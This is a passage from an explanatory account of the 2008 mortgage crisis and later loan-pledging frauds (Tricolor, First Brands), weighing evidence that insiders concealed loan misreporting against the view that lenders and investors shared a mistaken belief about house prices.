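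Levitin's larger fear did not come true. In *Rajamin v. Deutsche Bank* (2014), a federal appeals court in New York held that borrowers could not enforce a securitization contract they had not signed. Unlike the critics, it also read New York trust law as letting bondholders approve a trustee's mistake afterwards, so they can challenge a late transfer, but the transfer is not automatically void. California's highest court was friendlier to borrowers in *Yvanova v. New Century* (2016). It allowed a homeowner who had lost her house to argue that her loan had never validly reached the trust, but did not decide whether she was right.

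Investors did win large sums from the banks, though mainly over false data about borrowers and houses. Bank of America agreed in 2011 to pay $8.5 billion to settle such claims.

The problems with the records came to light after the crash, so they cannot explain why so few people foresaw the losses. They do show that information could disappear without anyone wanting to hide it, since no one in the chain gained from a missing assignment. Robo-signing was different because the people who swore to the affidavits knew they had not checked the files.

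### Tricolor and First Brands: the same collateral, pledged twice

The Congressional Oversight Panel pointed out that even good paperwork cannot prove that a seller had not already sold the loans to someone else. A contract of sale and a list of loans are evidence only that the seller transferred them. In September 2025 two American companies failed amid accusations that they had deliberately exploited this limitation.

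Tricolor sold used cars on credit to people with weak credit and borrowed against the loans from banks and bond investors. Prosecutors allege in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) that the company had pledged $2.2 billion of collateral by August 2025 but had only $1.4 billion. They say it pledged the same car loans to more than one lender and altered data so that nearly worthless loans looked acceptable. Each lender had its own list of pledged loans, which could look complete unless someone compared it with another lender's. In a secretly recorded call, Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, allegedly worried that an auditor might ask to see a loan's record on the screen.

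The former finance chief and another finance executive pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2025, and the former chief operating officer did so in June 2026, as Law360 reported in *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. Chu pleaded not guilty. A judge set his trial for October 19, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges* (2026), and Chu asked for a delay. In August the judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge but did not decide whether Chu was guilty.

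The SEC sued Chu and the two finance executives the same month (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). The SEC alleges that they told bond investors the loans were free of other claims while knowing that Tricolor had pledged many of them elsewhere or soon would. Those investors were still owed more than $945 million when the company failed.

First Brands, a car parts maker, filed for bankruptcy with $12 million in its corporate accounts and more than $9 billion in liabilities. It had raised money by selling its customers' unpaid invoices to finance firms, a practice called factoring. In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), prosecutors allege that it sold some invoices twice, inflated others and created more for sales that never happened. They also allege that companies owned by its founder, Patrick James, borrowed against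 inventory that First Brands had already pledged to its main lenders.

One former executive, Peter Brumbergs, pleaded guilty in January 2026. *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (Parlato, 2026), part of a series that questions whether James directed the fraud, reports that a second had done so by June. James and his brother Edward, also a former executive, pleaded not guilty. Their trial was set for July 13, but by April they were seeking a postponement, with 7 million pages of evidence to read, according to *Former First Brands executives push for delay in criminal trial* (Trucks, Parts, Service). The bankrupt company has also sued James, who replied that it was trying to blame him for its own wrongdoing, according to *Patrick James urges court to toss First Brands fraudulent transfer suit* (Octus).

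On August 24, 2026, the bankruptcy judge rejected First Brands' plan to reorganize and ordered its liquidation, according to Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*. The plan had depended on winning money from future lawsuits, which the judge did not consider feasible.

A register that every lender had to search before lending could have caught a car loan pledged twice. It would have done little to catch invoices for sales that never happened, because each fake invoice would have appeared as a new entry with no earlier claim on it.

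## The view that insiders knew and concealed the risk

John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, concludes that banks knowingly gave investors false data about the loans behind their mortgage bonds before 2008. He bases this on a decade of research, which he reviewed in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2021. On this view, people inside the securitization chain had the information and kept it from buyers, rather than losing it along the way.

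Griffin starts with how firms in the chain were paid. Each was supposed to catch bad loans, but each depended on the securitizing bank for business, directly or indirectly. Appraisers needed work from lenders, lenders needed banks to buy their loans, and rating agencies and CDO managers needed deals from banks. The securitizing bank could earn more by selling bad loans as good ones than by selling good loans. Griffin grants that most businesses face similar conflicts, so his case depends on evidence that the firms gave in to them.

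### What the loan data left out

A prospectus included averages such as the share of borrowers who would live in the home and the size of the loans relative to the value of the homes. Years later, researchers compared the data behind these averages with independent records of the same loans.

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared the data given to investors with credit bureau records to check whether loans reported as having no second mortgage in fact had one. They found false information about the borrower's equity in 7 to 14 percent of loans, and these loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar ones. The problem appeared in bonds from every reputable seller. The false information probably entered late in the chain, which suggests that someone earlier had the correct facts.

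In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) looked for hidden second mortgages, landlords who claimed to live in the home, and appraisals well above automated estimates of the home's value. They found at least one of these in 48.8 percent of loans. These loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. The problems were about as common in loans with full documentation as in those with little.

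The table adds research on incomes, which that total leaves out.

| Misstated fact | Independent check | How common | Who probably knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second mortgage | Credit bureau files and other loan records | About 10% of loans | The lender, which often made both loans |
| Borrower will live in the house | Borrower's address | About 7% of loans | Mainly the borrower |
| Value of the house | Computer valuation of a kind that banks used | Most of the remaining loans in the 48.8% | Appraiser, lender and any bank that ran the valuation |
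| Borrower's income | Estimated income, or tax data for the same area | In loans with little documentation, 7 to 13% too high at one bank, and 20 to 25% too high among low-income borrowers at another | Borrower, and probably the lender |

Hidden second mortgages are the best evidence that insiders knew. In two-thirds of these cases, the same lender had made both loans, so it almost certainly knew about the second. Landlords who posed as residents are weaker evidence, because borrowers seem to have done most of the lying and the rate did not vary systematically between lenders. These two signs together account for at most 17 percent of loans, so at least 32 of the 48.8 percentage points come from the appraisal measure alone.

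In 2018, Demiroglu and James proposed a possible innocent explanation for high appraisals. Appraisers make random errors in both directions, but a low appraisal can stop a loan. The appraisals on loans that go ahead would then be too high on average, even if every appraiser is honest. Kruger and Maturana replied in 2020 that random errors of a realistic size do not produce the bias in the data. They also examined applications that New Century had not funded and found that low appraisals had stopped very few of them.

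According to Griffin, 45 percent of appraisals matched the sale price exactly, although the profession's guidance forbids appraisers to aim for that price. The upward bias in appraisals was much larger when it brought the loan to a round percentage of the home's value, such as 80 percent. Appraisers who valued homes below the contract price got less repeat business, and more than 11,000 appraisers signed a petition about pressure from lenders.

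Lenders could have caught many of the overstated incomes. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida found in 2016 that most of the overstatement in low-documentation loans came from employees who received a regular tax form from their employer, which a lender could have requested to verify their pay.

Some lenders' own staff found problems. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how New Century's quality assurance staff reported severe errors in the loans they audited. A senior executive recommended removing their results from the company's performance statistics, and the company later dissolved the department. Darcy Parmer, a former fraud analyst at Wells Fargo, testified that the bank funded at least half of the loans she flagged. The FBI found insiders involved in 80 percent of fraud cases, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Mortgage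 Fraud Fueled the Financial Crisis—and Could Again*, though cases that reach the FBI may not be typical of misreported loans.

Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that the records for loans that lenders kept omitted more than 40 percent of second mortgages. Lenders had no reason to deceive themselves, so poor record-keeping or borrowers who hid a loan from another lender probably explain some of the omissions in securitized pools too. Neither would explain omissions by a lender that had made both loans.

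### The loans that failed Clayton's checks

The most direct evidence about the banks comes from Clayton Holdings, the largest of the firms they paid to check loans. Keith Johnson, its former president, put its market share at 50 to 70 percent. Clayton gave each loan it reviewed one of three grades:

- Grade 1: the loan met the lender's guidelines and the bank's own requirements.
- Grade 2: it broke them but had an offsetting strength, such as a large down payment.
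- Grade 3: it broke them and had no sufficient offsetting strength.

Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans and gave 255,802 of them, or 28 percent, a failing grade, according to company documents reported by HuffPost. The banks waived the objection and accepted 100,653 of these, which was 39 percent of the failures and 11 percent of all the loans reviewed. The table gives the figures for five of the banks.

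| Bank | Loans that failed | Share of failures the bank accepted | Accepted failures as a share of all loans reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 13% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| JPMorgan | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Lehman Brothers | 26% | 37% | 10% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| All banks in Clayton's figures | 28% | 39% | 11% |

Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, told the Commission in *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010) that clients usually chose 10 to 20 percent of a pool for review. Late in the boom, samples could be as small as 5 percent. Johnson agreed with the Commission's chairman that banks appeared not to examine the rest. If the unchecked loans resembled the sample, the banks would have accepted up to a million loans that Clayton would have failed. That estimate may be too high, because some clients deliberately sampled the loans that looked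 riskiest.

Lenders often offered loans for sale again after banks had rejected them. Fremont, a large subprime lender, kept putting a loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times. If each buyer checked a random 10 percent of the pool, the chance that all three would check a particular bad loan was one in a thousand.

Banks used the defects in Clayton's reports to negotiate lower prices for loan pools, and could then sell bonds backed by those pools without mentioning the defects. The prospectuses warned in general terms that "a substantial number" of the loans might be exceptions to the lender's guidelines. But they described these exceptions as loans with compensating strengths, and a loan that Clayton failed had, by definition, too few. Beal knew of no prospectus that referred to Clayton's work, but Johnson remembered one European deal that did.

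An SEC rule required the sellers of registered bonds to describe the lending standards and how far lenders could override them, but Shelley Parratt, an SEC deputy director, told the Commission that her staff "didn't review the prospectus supplements", the documents that described each deal. Most CDOs did not have to be registered.

Johnson also offered the data to the rating agencies. He said he met with S&P in 2006 and with Fitch and Moody's in 2007, and HuffPost reported several meetings over the two years. By his account, the agencies thought the information was "great" but turned it down because an agency that used it would have given lower ratings and lost business to its rivals. Johnson was trying to sell them a product, and his explanation of their motives is a plausible guess.

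Beal cautioned that a loan with a failing grade was not necessarily bad. A loan could fail because its appraisal lacked support, a document was missing or the borrower was slightly over a debt limit. Some banks added their own requirements to the lender's, which produced more failures, and Moody's pointed out that a strict bank with many waivers could end up with a safer pool than a lax bank with none. It is therefore hard to rank the banks by their failure rates, but none of this explains why they told investors nothing.

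### Ratings that matched the competition

Griffin also accuses the rating agencies of concealment, citing a 2012 study in which he and Dragon Tang compared the ratings of CDOs with the results of the agencies' models. Analysts had made adjustments outside the models, and these became more generous between 2004 and 2007. Without the adjustments, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB.

A second study, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang in 2013, looked for a motive. Moody's and S&P used very different models but agreed on an AAA rating 93 percent of the time. When one agency's model gave AA and its rival's gave AAA, the first agency often adjusted its rating upward to match. Analysts might have had good reasons for adjustments that their models could not capture, but the CDOs with larger adjustments did worse. When the agencies downgraded the bonds during the crisis, they went back to their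 models' results without the adjustments.

Senior management at Moody's knew about the pressure. In October 2007 its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, wrote to his board that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers gave their business to the agency that required the least protection for the highest rating.

S&P accepted the facts about its delayed CDO model when it settled the case for $1.375 billion. Its code of conduct had barred analysts from considering the issuer's fee. Even so, Griffin does not claim that the agencies foresaw how lenders' practices would make house prices move together across the country. An analyst could have known that a rating was generous and still been surprised by the losses.

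CDO managers faced similar pressure. Chernenko found in 2017 that managers who accepted the worst mortgage bonds won more deals from the banks. The best-known case is Abacus 2007-AC1, a CDO that Goldman Sachs arranged. The SEC charged the bank with misstating and omitting key facts about it, and Goldman paid $550 million to settle in July 2010. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that downgrades of the bonds behind 14 Abacus deals were milder than in the average CDO with similar ratings and yields, but that the Abacus bonds did worse than average after allowing for other visible features. The rest of the market was therefore not much better than the Abacus deals.

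### Whether lenders stopped checking

A lender that never checked a borrower did not know of any risk to conceal. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that firms traded securities they "never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective", and only the last of these fits Griffin's charge of concealment. Economists have therefore argued about whether the ease of selling loans made lenders careless.

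In 2010, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig used borrowers' credit scores to test whether lenders checked loans less carefully when they expected to sell them. Securitizers preferred scores of 620 or more, so a lender could sell a loan to someone with 621 more easily than a loan to someone with 619, although the two borrowers were almost identical. If lenders had checked both with equal care, the borrower with 621 should have been very slightly safer. Instead, default rates jumped just above 620, and the researchers concluded that lenders did check less carefully when they expected to sell. A follow-up study found that borrowers just above 620 were also distinctly worse on facts that lenders did not report to buyers, such as whether a borrower was self-employed.

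Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman accepted the jump in defaults but disputed its cause. They traced the 620 line to lenders' rules, which followed guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 1990s to look harder at borrowers with lower credit scores. Lenders with such a rule would check borrowers above 620 less closely whether or not they planned to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman also found parts of the market where defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not. If they are right, the jump is poor evidence that securitization made lenders careless.

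Griffin and Maturana found that hidden second mortgages also jumped at such cutoffs, which Griffin takes as a sign that securitization encouraged misreporting. Bubb and Kaufman's argument weakens that inference as well. But Griffin's case also rests on the banks that bought the loans, which had reports like Clayton's.

### Settlements and one trial

Banks have paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over mortgage securities, by Griffin's count. The Justice Department's cases covered 11 major banks and more than 4,500 securities, over 70 percent of the private market by value. In 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $13 billion, then a record, according to an announcement cited in a court filing by the National Credit Union Administration (2015). The banks also accepted statements of fact describing how staff pooled loans that failed the guidelines and ignored computer valuations showing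 that appraisals were inflated.

No judge or jury tests the facts in a settlement. A bank may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, even if it thinks it could win. But it has less reason to sign a detailed account of misconduct that it believes is false, particularly when investors can use that account in their own lawsuits.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency's suit against the Japanese bank Nomura did go to trial. Judge Denise Cote ruled in May 2015 that Nomura's documents had misdescribed the loans, and she called the falsity "enormous" even by a conservative measure, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking reports. The ruling is strong evidence of misreporting but weaker evidence of deliberate concealment, because the securities law in the case did not require proof of intent to deceive.

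Criminal courts have barely considered intent. Griffin counts one conviction for defrauding a bank after the 2008 crisis, compared with more than 1,700 bankers imprisoned after hundreds of American savings banks failed in the late 1980s. He and two co-authors also found that employees who had worked on the misreported securities, including some who had signed the documents, were promoted at about the same rate as their colleagues. Griffin reads this as a sign that their superiors approved of their conduct. He blames the lack of convictions on weak enforcement, though prosecutors may also have lacked proof of what particular people knew.

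Griffin discloses an interest in the outcome beyond his government consulting, because a second company he owns, Integra REC, is a party to lawsuits against banks over mortgage fraud. However, Piskorski and colleagues independently found widespread misreporting using different data.

### How much the misreporting mattered

Griffin's boldest claim is that fraud helped drive house prices up and then down. According to the American Economic Association's *Fraud and the financial crisis* (2022), prices fell by an average of 44.6 percent between 2007 and 2010 in California zip codes where lenders with the worst records had made more than 15 percent of the loans, and by 5.4 percent where those lenders had made less than 3 percent.

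Griffin concedes that this is a correlation and that most studies in the field lack strong causal designs. He looks for the explanation that best fits many separate pieces of evidence and acknowledges that rival explanations have merit. He also doubts that the data can separate the effect of fraud from that of reckless but legal lending by the same companies.

Griffin agrees with Gorton and Judge that investors at the end of the chain did not know what they were buying. Piskorski and colleagues found that bonds with more hidden second mortgages paid no more interest, and Kruger and Maturana found the same for inflated appraisals. Investors who knew of these problems would have demanded a higher return.

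Paul Willen, Chris Foote and Kris Gerardi, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, argue in the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) that investors allowed for misreporting. People who buy used cars expect some of them to be bad and pay less for all of them, and bond buyers could have done the same. Investors also forecast defaults from the record of earlier loans, so if misreporting was just as common in those loans, the forecasts already accounted for it. The rate of misreporting hardly changed between 2005 and 2007.

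The argument that insiders knew and concealed the risk is compatible with the evidence on yields. Buyers who suspect every deal equally will not demand extra interest on the worst ones, so the yields show only that investors could not tell the deals apart. Griffin answers that the extra interest on these bonds, 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, was far too small to cover their defects.

Willen and his co-authors then supposed that investors had believed everything in the data. The largest estimate in a 2013 draft by Piskorski and colleagues was that 15 percent of home-purchase loans had some misreporting and that these were 1.6 times as likely to default. Actual defaults would then exceed the forecast by a factor of:

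- (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 1.6) = 1.09

Misreporting would raise a default forecast of 8 percent to 8.72 percent. Defaults on subprime loans made in 2006 exceeded expectations by about 40 percentage points, so misreporting would explain 0.72 of those points. Griffin and Maturana's figures are higher: 48 percent of loans were misreported, and those loans had a 51 percent higher risk of delinquency. If delinquency stands in for default, the forecast would rise by a factor of about 1.24, to about 10 percent, which would explain about 2 of the 40 points.

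Two more percentage points of defaults can still matter a great deal to a thin tranche. If each default costs half of the loan, defaults of 8 percent in the $100 pool described earlier cost $4, the point at which the BBB slice starts to lose money. Defaults of 10 percent cost $5 and wipe out a third of that slice. Misreporting on this scale could therefore hurt the BBB bonds that filled the CDOs. It could not by itself cause losses in the AAA slice, which was safe until the pool had lost $22. The calculation leaves out any effect of fraud on house prices, which is why that disputed link matters so much to Griffin's case.

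A bank that knew its loans were bad may not have known that its bonds would fail together. Clayton's reviewers could tell a bank that a loan broke the rules, but their grades did not predict how thousands of such loans would perform if house prices fell nationwide. Griffin himself finds "no clear academic consensus" on whether top bankers saw the crisis coming. He suspects they had turned against subprime mortgages but believed their banks had hedged the risk, and did not expect the market to collapse so fast.

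## The view that everyone shared a mistaken belief about house prices

Foote, Gerardi and Willen, the Federal Reserve economists who estimated that misreporting explained few of the defaults, attribute the rest to mistaken expectations about house prices. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), they argue that borrowers, lenders and investors mostly made sensible decisions given those expectations. On this view, investors could work out what would happen to their bonds if prices fell, and many did, but they thought a fall too unlikely to worry about.

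Foote and colleagues base this view on twelve facts about the mortgage market, several about how little it had changed and others about what borrowers and investors knew. Federal guarantees had let veterans buy homes with almost no down payment since 1944, lenders had sold loans to investors since at least the 1950s, and loans without full proof of income had spread in the 1980s. None of these practices explains why the boom came when it did.

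### What borrowers and investors could see

Foote and colleagues examined about 2.6 million foreclosures from 2007 to 2010 and found that 84 percent of the borrowers were still making their original payment when they first fell behind. Only 12 percent had seen the payment rise. This is evidence against the common account of the crisis, in which brokers lured borrowers into loans whose payments later jumped. The economists also compared three batches of subprime loans with a two-year starting rate. The batch from January 2007 did worst, even though its payments never increased because market rates had dropped so far by 2009.

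These figures rule out payment jumps as the main trigger, but they do not show that borrowers could afford the original payment. Someone whose application overstated their income could fall behind within months at the starting rate. Foote and colleagues point out that even the riskiest kinds of loan had mostly worked until prices fell. In 2007, only about 10 percent of borrowers who had taken out loans with little or no documentation in 2005 were seriously behind. Some of the others had refinanced, which the economists count as a success. But refinancing was easy while prices rose, so the low failure rate is weak evidence that these borrowers could have kept paying.

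Investors had a great deal of data on the loans. A prospectus showed, for example, what share of borrowers had credit scores between 600 and 619, and many sellers also supplied a file on every loan. Sellers used four-letter codes such as SIVA, for "stated income, verified assets", so buyers knew when a lender had not checked a borrower's income. After the sale, investors received monthly figures on each loan's balance, interest rate and late payments. Most ran these figures through Intex, a program that contained the payment rules of each deal.

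Foote and colleagues cite research showing that Intex users could value mortgage CDOs accurately throughout the crisis. This finding seems to contradict Gorton's view that CDO buyers could not trace the risk down to the loans. But during the crisis, users could base their loss forecasts on defaults that had already begun, whereas in 2005 they had to guess how house prices would change.

The economists also note that firms at the center of the mortgage business suffered some of the largest losses, and that the biggest winners were outsiders who had bet on a fall in house prices.

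### Lehman's five scenarios

In August 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu estimated losses, as a share of the original loan balance, on a pool of new subprime loans under five paths for house prices.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
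| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The average loss, weighted by these probabilities, is 6.0 percent. In the meltdown scenario, prices fall a total of 14 percent. Assuming each foreclosure recovers half of the debt, about a third of the loans in that scenario end in foreclosure.

Over the next three years, prices fell slightly more than in the meltdown scenario, and then kept falling. By 2008, market prices implied losses of 17 to 22 percent on similar loans, and by 2012 forecast losses were about 22 percent. The analysts had therefore estimated the effect of a fall in prices well, but mistakenly gave such a fall only a 5 percent chance. Even their base scenario was optimistic, since the economist Robert Shiller calculated that American house prices had risen by less than 1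 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, tested whether the Lehman report was typical. They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

- growth in foreclosures = (effect of prices on foreclosures) × (change in prices)

Gerardi and colleagues read reports that five large banks had written between 2004 and 2006, and found that most of the banks' analysts understood how house prices affected mortgage delinquencies. In April 2006, JPMorgan's analysts found that 20 percent of loans were delinquent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans, compared with 2 percent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88 percent. Extending JPMorgan's estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35 percent. When prices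 did fall by about that much, the actual rate was 39 percent.

In September 2005, Standard & Poor's tested a scenario in which house prices fell 30 percent for half of a mortgage pool and 10 percent for the other half. It expected the pool to lose only 5.8 percent, with no harm to any investment-grade bond. Analysts at one of the banks replied that their own loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high.

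Most analysts were wrong about house prices. One bank's report called the risk of a national decline "remote" because American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. JPMorgan's analysts repeatedly reported signs of stabilization from December 2006, and in September 2007 they titled a report "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation). Their next report, in November, was titled "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September".

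The record encouraged this confidence. Of the 4,826 mortgage securities that S&P had rated BBB between 1978 and 2004, 1.2 percent had defaulted, and upgrades had outnumbered downgrades by more than five to one. The industry's loan data also made subprime borrowers look safer than they were, because someone who refinanced twice and then defaulted appeared as two successful loans and one failure. Gerardi and colleagues avoided this problem by using Massachusetts property records, which follow each homeowner until they sell or lose the house and cover a fall in prices in the early 1990s. As far as they could tell, few in the industry had used these records.

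### Why a 5 percent chance was still too high for an AAA rating

The mistake about house prices cannot explain everything. In the $100 mortgage pool described earlier, a loss of $17 wipes out every slice below AA and about half of the AA slice, so a CDO made of BBB slices would lose everything. The Lehman analysts' own probabilities implied at least a 5 percent chance of this, which is large for a bond that is supposed to be nearly riskless and about fifty times the five-year default rate of AAA corporate bonds.

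Anyone who accepted Lehman's probabilities and worked out what they implied for a CDO should therefore have rejected its AAA ratings. The same reasoning casts less doubt on the AAA tranches of the original pools, which a 17 percent loss would not have reached. Actual losses on bonds from 2006 fit this pattern. Investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA tranches of private mortgage securities, but on about 90 percent of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs.

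Foote and colleagues call this difference one of the great puzzles of the crisis. Like MacKenzie, they attribute it to the separation between CDO analysts and mortgage analysts. UBS's mortgage analysts warned that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB subprime bonds, while UBS was creating and buying CDOs of such bonds. Foote and colleagues concede that information and incentive problems may have existed "between different floors of the same Wall Street firm". That is a large concession, since the CDOs did most of the damage to the financial system.

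### What bankers did with their own houses

Analysts' reports help to sell bonds, so they may not show what the analysts believed. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked instead at what people in the business did with their own money. They drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a securitization industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at banks, lenders and investment firms. For comparison, they chose 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. They used public records to trace each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

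If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold houses before 2007, or at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones.

| Measure | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
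| Effect of buying and selling on returns, 2000 to 2010, compared with keeping the homes owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

Securitization managers bought more homes in 2005 than stock analysts did, and the gap remains after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes. The gap between the managers and real estate lawyers could be due to chance. The managers' extra buying was greatest in Southern California, where the boom was larger than in New York, although that comparison covers only about 50 people. Managers who sold mortgage bonds did worse with their own houses than managers who bought the bonds for investors. A preliminary version, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), also found that the lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers.

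Higher pay may account for some of the purchases. The managers' average income at the time of buying a home rose by 37 percent between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16 percent for the stock analysts. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by comparing house values with incomes, and find little sign that the managers were more cautious than the others. Some managers may have bet against housing through other investments, which the researchers could not see, although such bets were hard to make.

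The study is good evidence that these managers did not foresee a general fall in house prices. It is much weaker evidence of what they knew about the loans they handled, since a trader could know that many loans in a pool were based on inflated appraisals and still expect a house in Connecticut to gain value.

### Neglected risk

Lehman's analysts had written down the meltdown scenario, so they had not overlooked it. But they spent no time discussing what it would do, although their own tables implied widespread downgrades. In 2012 the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a theory of how markets behave when people leave an unlikely outcome out of their thinking:

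1. Investors want safe bonds, but consider only the outcomes that come readily to mind. A national fall in house prices is not one of them.
2. Banks design bonds that pay in full in every outcome investors consider. They sell far more of these than they could if investors considered them all.
3. Bad news brings the neglected outcome to mind. Investors learn that the bonds were never safe, and many try to sell at once.

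Lehman's table shows why a neglected risk matters more for safe bonds than for risky ones. Leaving out the meltdown scenario lowers the expected loss only from 6.0 to 5.4 percent, but it lowers the worst loss considered from 17.1 to 11.1 percent. If the pessimistic scenario is left out as well, the worst loss considered is 5.6 percent, and any bond that can withstand a 6 percent loss looks completely safe.

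The theory fits the panic of August 2007, when lenders pulled out of vehicles that held few subprime bonds. House prices had fallen only a little by then, but the idea that they could fall across the country had become hard to ignore. The theory is less helpful in explaining why prices rose. Cheng and colleagues note that demand for safe bonds may have encouraged banks to create more of them, which expanded credit and pushed up house prices, in which case the belief in safety helped make housing riskier.

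### Falling prices or weaker loans

If the main mistake was about house prices, falling prices rather than weaker loans should account for most of the rise in defaults. Gerardi and colleagues tested this by comparing subprime loans from 1999 to 2004 with those from 2005 and 2006. Within a year, 4.60 percent of the earlier loans and 9.28 percent of the later ones had defaulted. The economists fitted a statistical model to the earlier loans and used it to predict defaults on the later ones from recorded features such as credit scores and down payments. The model predicted a default rate of 4.55 percent, so the recorded features explained none of the increase.

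The later loans were somewhat riskier, mainly because borrowers had less of their own money in the house. Small down payments did little harm while prices were rising, when the earlier loans were made, but became dangerous once prices fell. A model fitted to the years of rising prices could not show that danger. The effects of riskier lending and falling prices are therefore hard to separate completely.

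In a second test, Gerardi and colleagues gave the models the actual path of house prices. A model that used data from 2000 to 2004 explained about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people in Massachusetts who had bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who had bought in 2005. The paper offers two explanations for the foreclosures the model missed: lenders may have lowered their standards in ways the data did not record, or the model may have underestimated how sharply foreclosures rise once borrowers owe more than their houses are worth. Gerardi and colleagues knew of no research that showed which explanation was right.

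In 2015, MIT economist Christopher Palmer re-examined the question with data that included much of the recovery. Subprime loans from 2006 and 2007 were about three times as likely to default within three years as those from 2003 and 2004. Palmer attributed about 30 percent of the difference to changes in borrowers and loans, and almost all of the rest to house prices. This supports Foote and colleagues' main point, but it attributes a larger share to weaker lending than the 2008 model did.

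### False data and the source of the boom

The claim that investors were well informed depends on the data being accurate. Griffin and Maturana found signs of misreporting in almost half of the loans they checked, so some of what investors saw was wrong. Foote and colleagues answer that everyone knew the incomes on loans without documentation were probably inflated, since the loans were coded to show that no one had checked them. The risk of careless lending was also public knowledge. In 1990 the journalist Lew Sichelman warned that lenders were passing questionable loans to "unsuspecting investors", and the Wall Street Journal covered the problem in 2005. In theory, buyers who fear hidden defects pay less and buy less, yet the market for these bonds grew rapidly. Foote and colleagues conclude that investors expected rising prices to cover any defects.

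This is a good answer on incomes, but it does not cover defects that the codes concealed. A loan recorded as having no second mortgage gave the buyer no reason for suspicion. Gerardi and colleagues themselves found evidence of this problem. About 16 percent of subprime loans had a reported debt of exactly 80 percent of the home's value. These loans defaulted more often than loans with slightly higher reported debts, but did not carry higher interest rates to compensate. They inferred that many of these borrowers had second mortgages that investors could not easily see.

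A more serious objection is that bad lending may have created the high prices that everyone misjudged. *Why Housing?* (2012), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, argues that the bubble came from the shift from government-backed to private securitization. In its account, banks and other go-betweens exploited the private market's information problems for short-term profit, and the resulting cheap credit pushed up prices. Griffin makes a similar argument about fraud.

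Foote and colleagues think optimism about house prices led to easier credit, rather than the reverse. They note that many home buyers in Massachusetts could still borrow with very small down payments in 2011, although prices had collapsed. But subprime lending had nearly disappeared by then, so credit had tightened in other ways. Comparisons between places support their view better. Spain, Australia and the United Kingdom had housing booms with few subprime loans, and parts of the American South and Midwest had no boom although the same kinds of loan were available there. The economists mention low interest rates and foreign savings as possible causes of the bubble, but "have no choice but to plead ignorance" about why it began.

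In *The Housing Boom and Bust* (2020), Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante used a model of the American economy and found that changing beliefs about future house prices drove the boom and the bust, while credit conditions had little effect on prices. The result depends on houses passing easily between landlords and owner-occupiers. In the model, renters who can suddenly get a mortgage buy from landlords, so more people own homes but prices hardly move.

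In *Do Credit Conditions Move House Prices?*, Daniel Greenwald and Adam Guren used past changes in the supply of credit to test whether credit affects house prices. They found that houses do not pass easily from landlords to owner-occupiers, so new buyers compete for a limited number of homes and bid up prices. They estimate that looser lending standards explain between 34 and 55 percent of the rise in house prices relative to rents. That leaves a large role for beliefs, but it also means that lenders helped raise the prices they used in their forecasts. Gerardi and colleagues assume that no single firm thought its own lending could move house prices. Each firm was probably right, but thousands of lenders and investors were loosening credit at the same time.

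## Whether anyone could have assembled the whole picture

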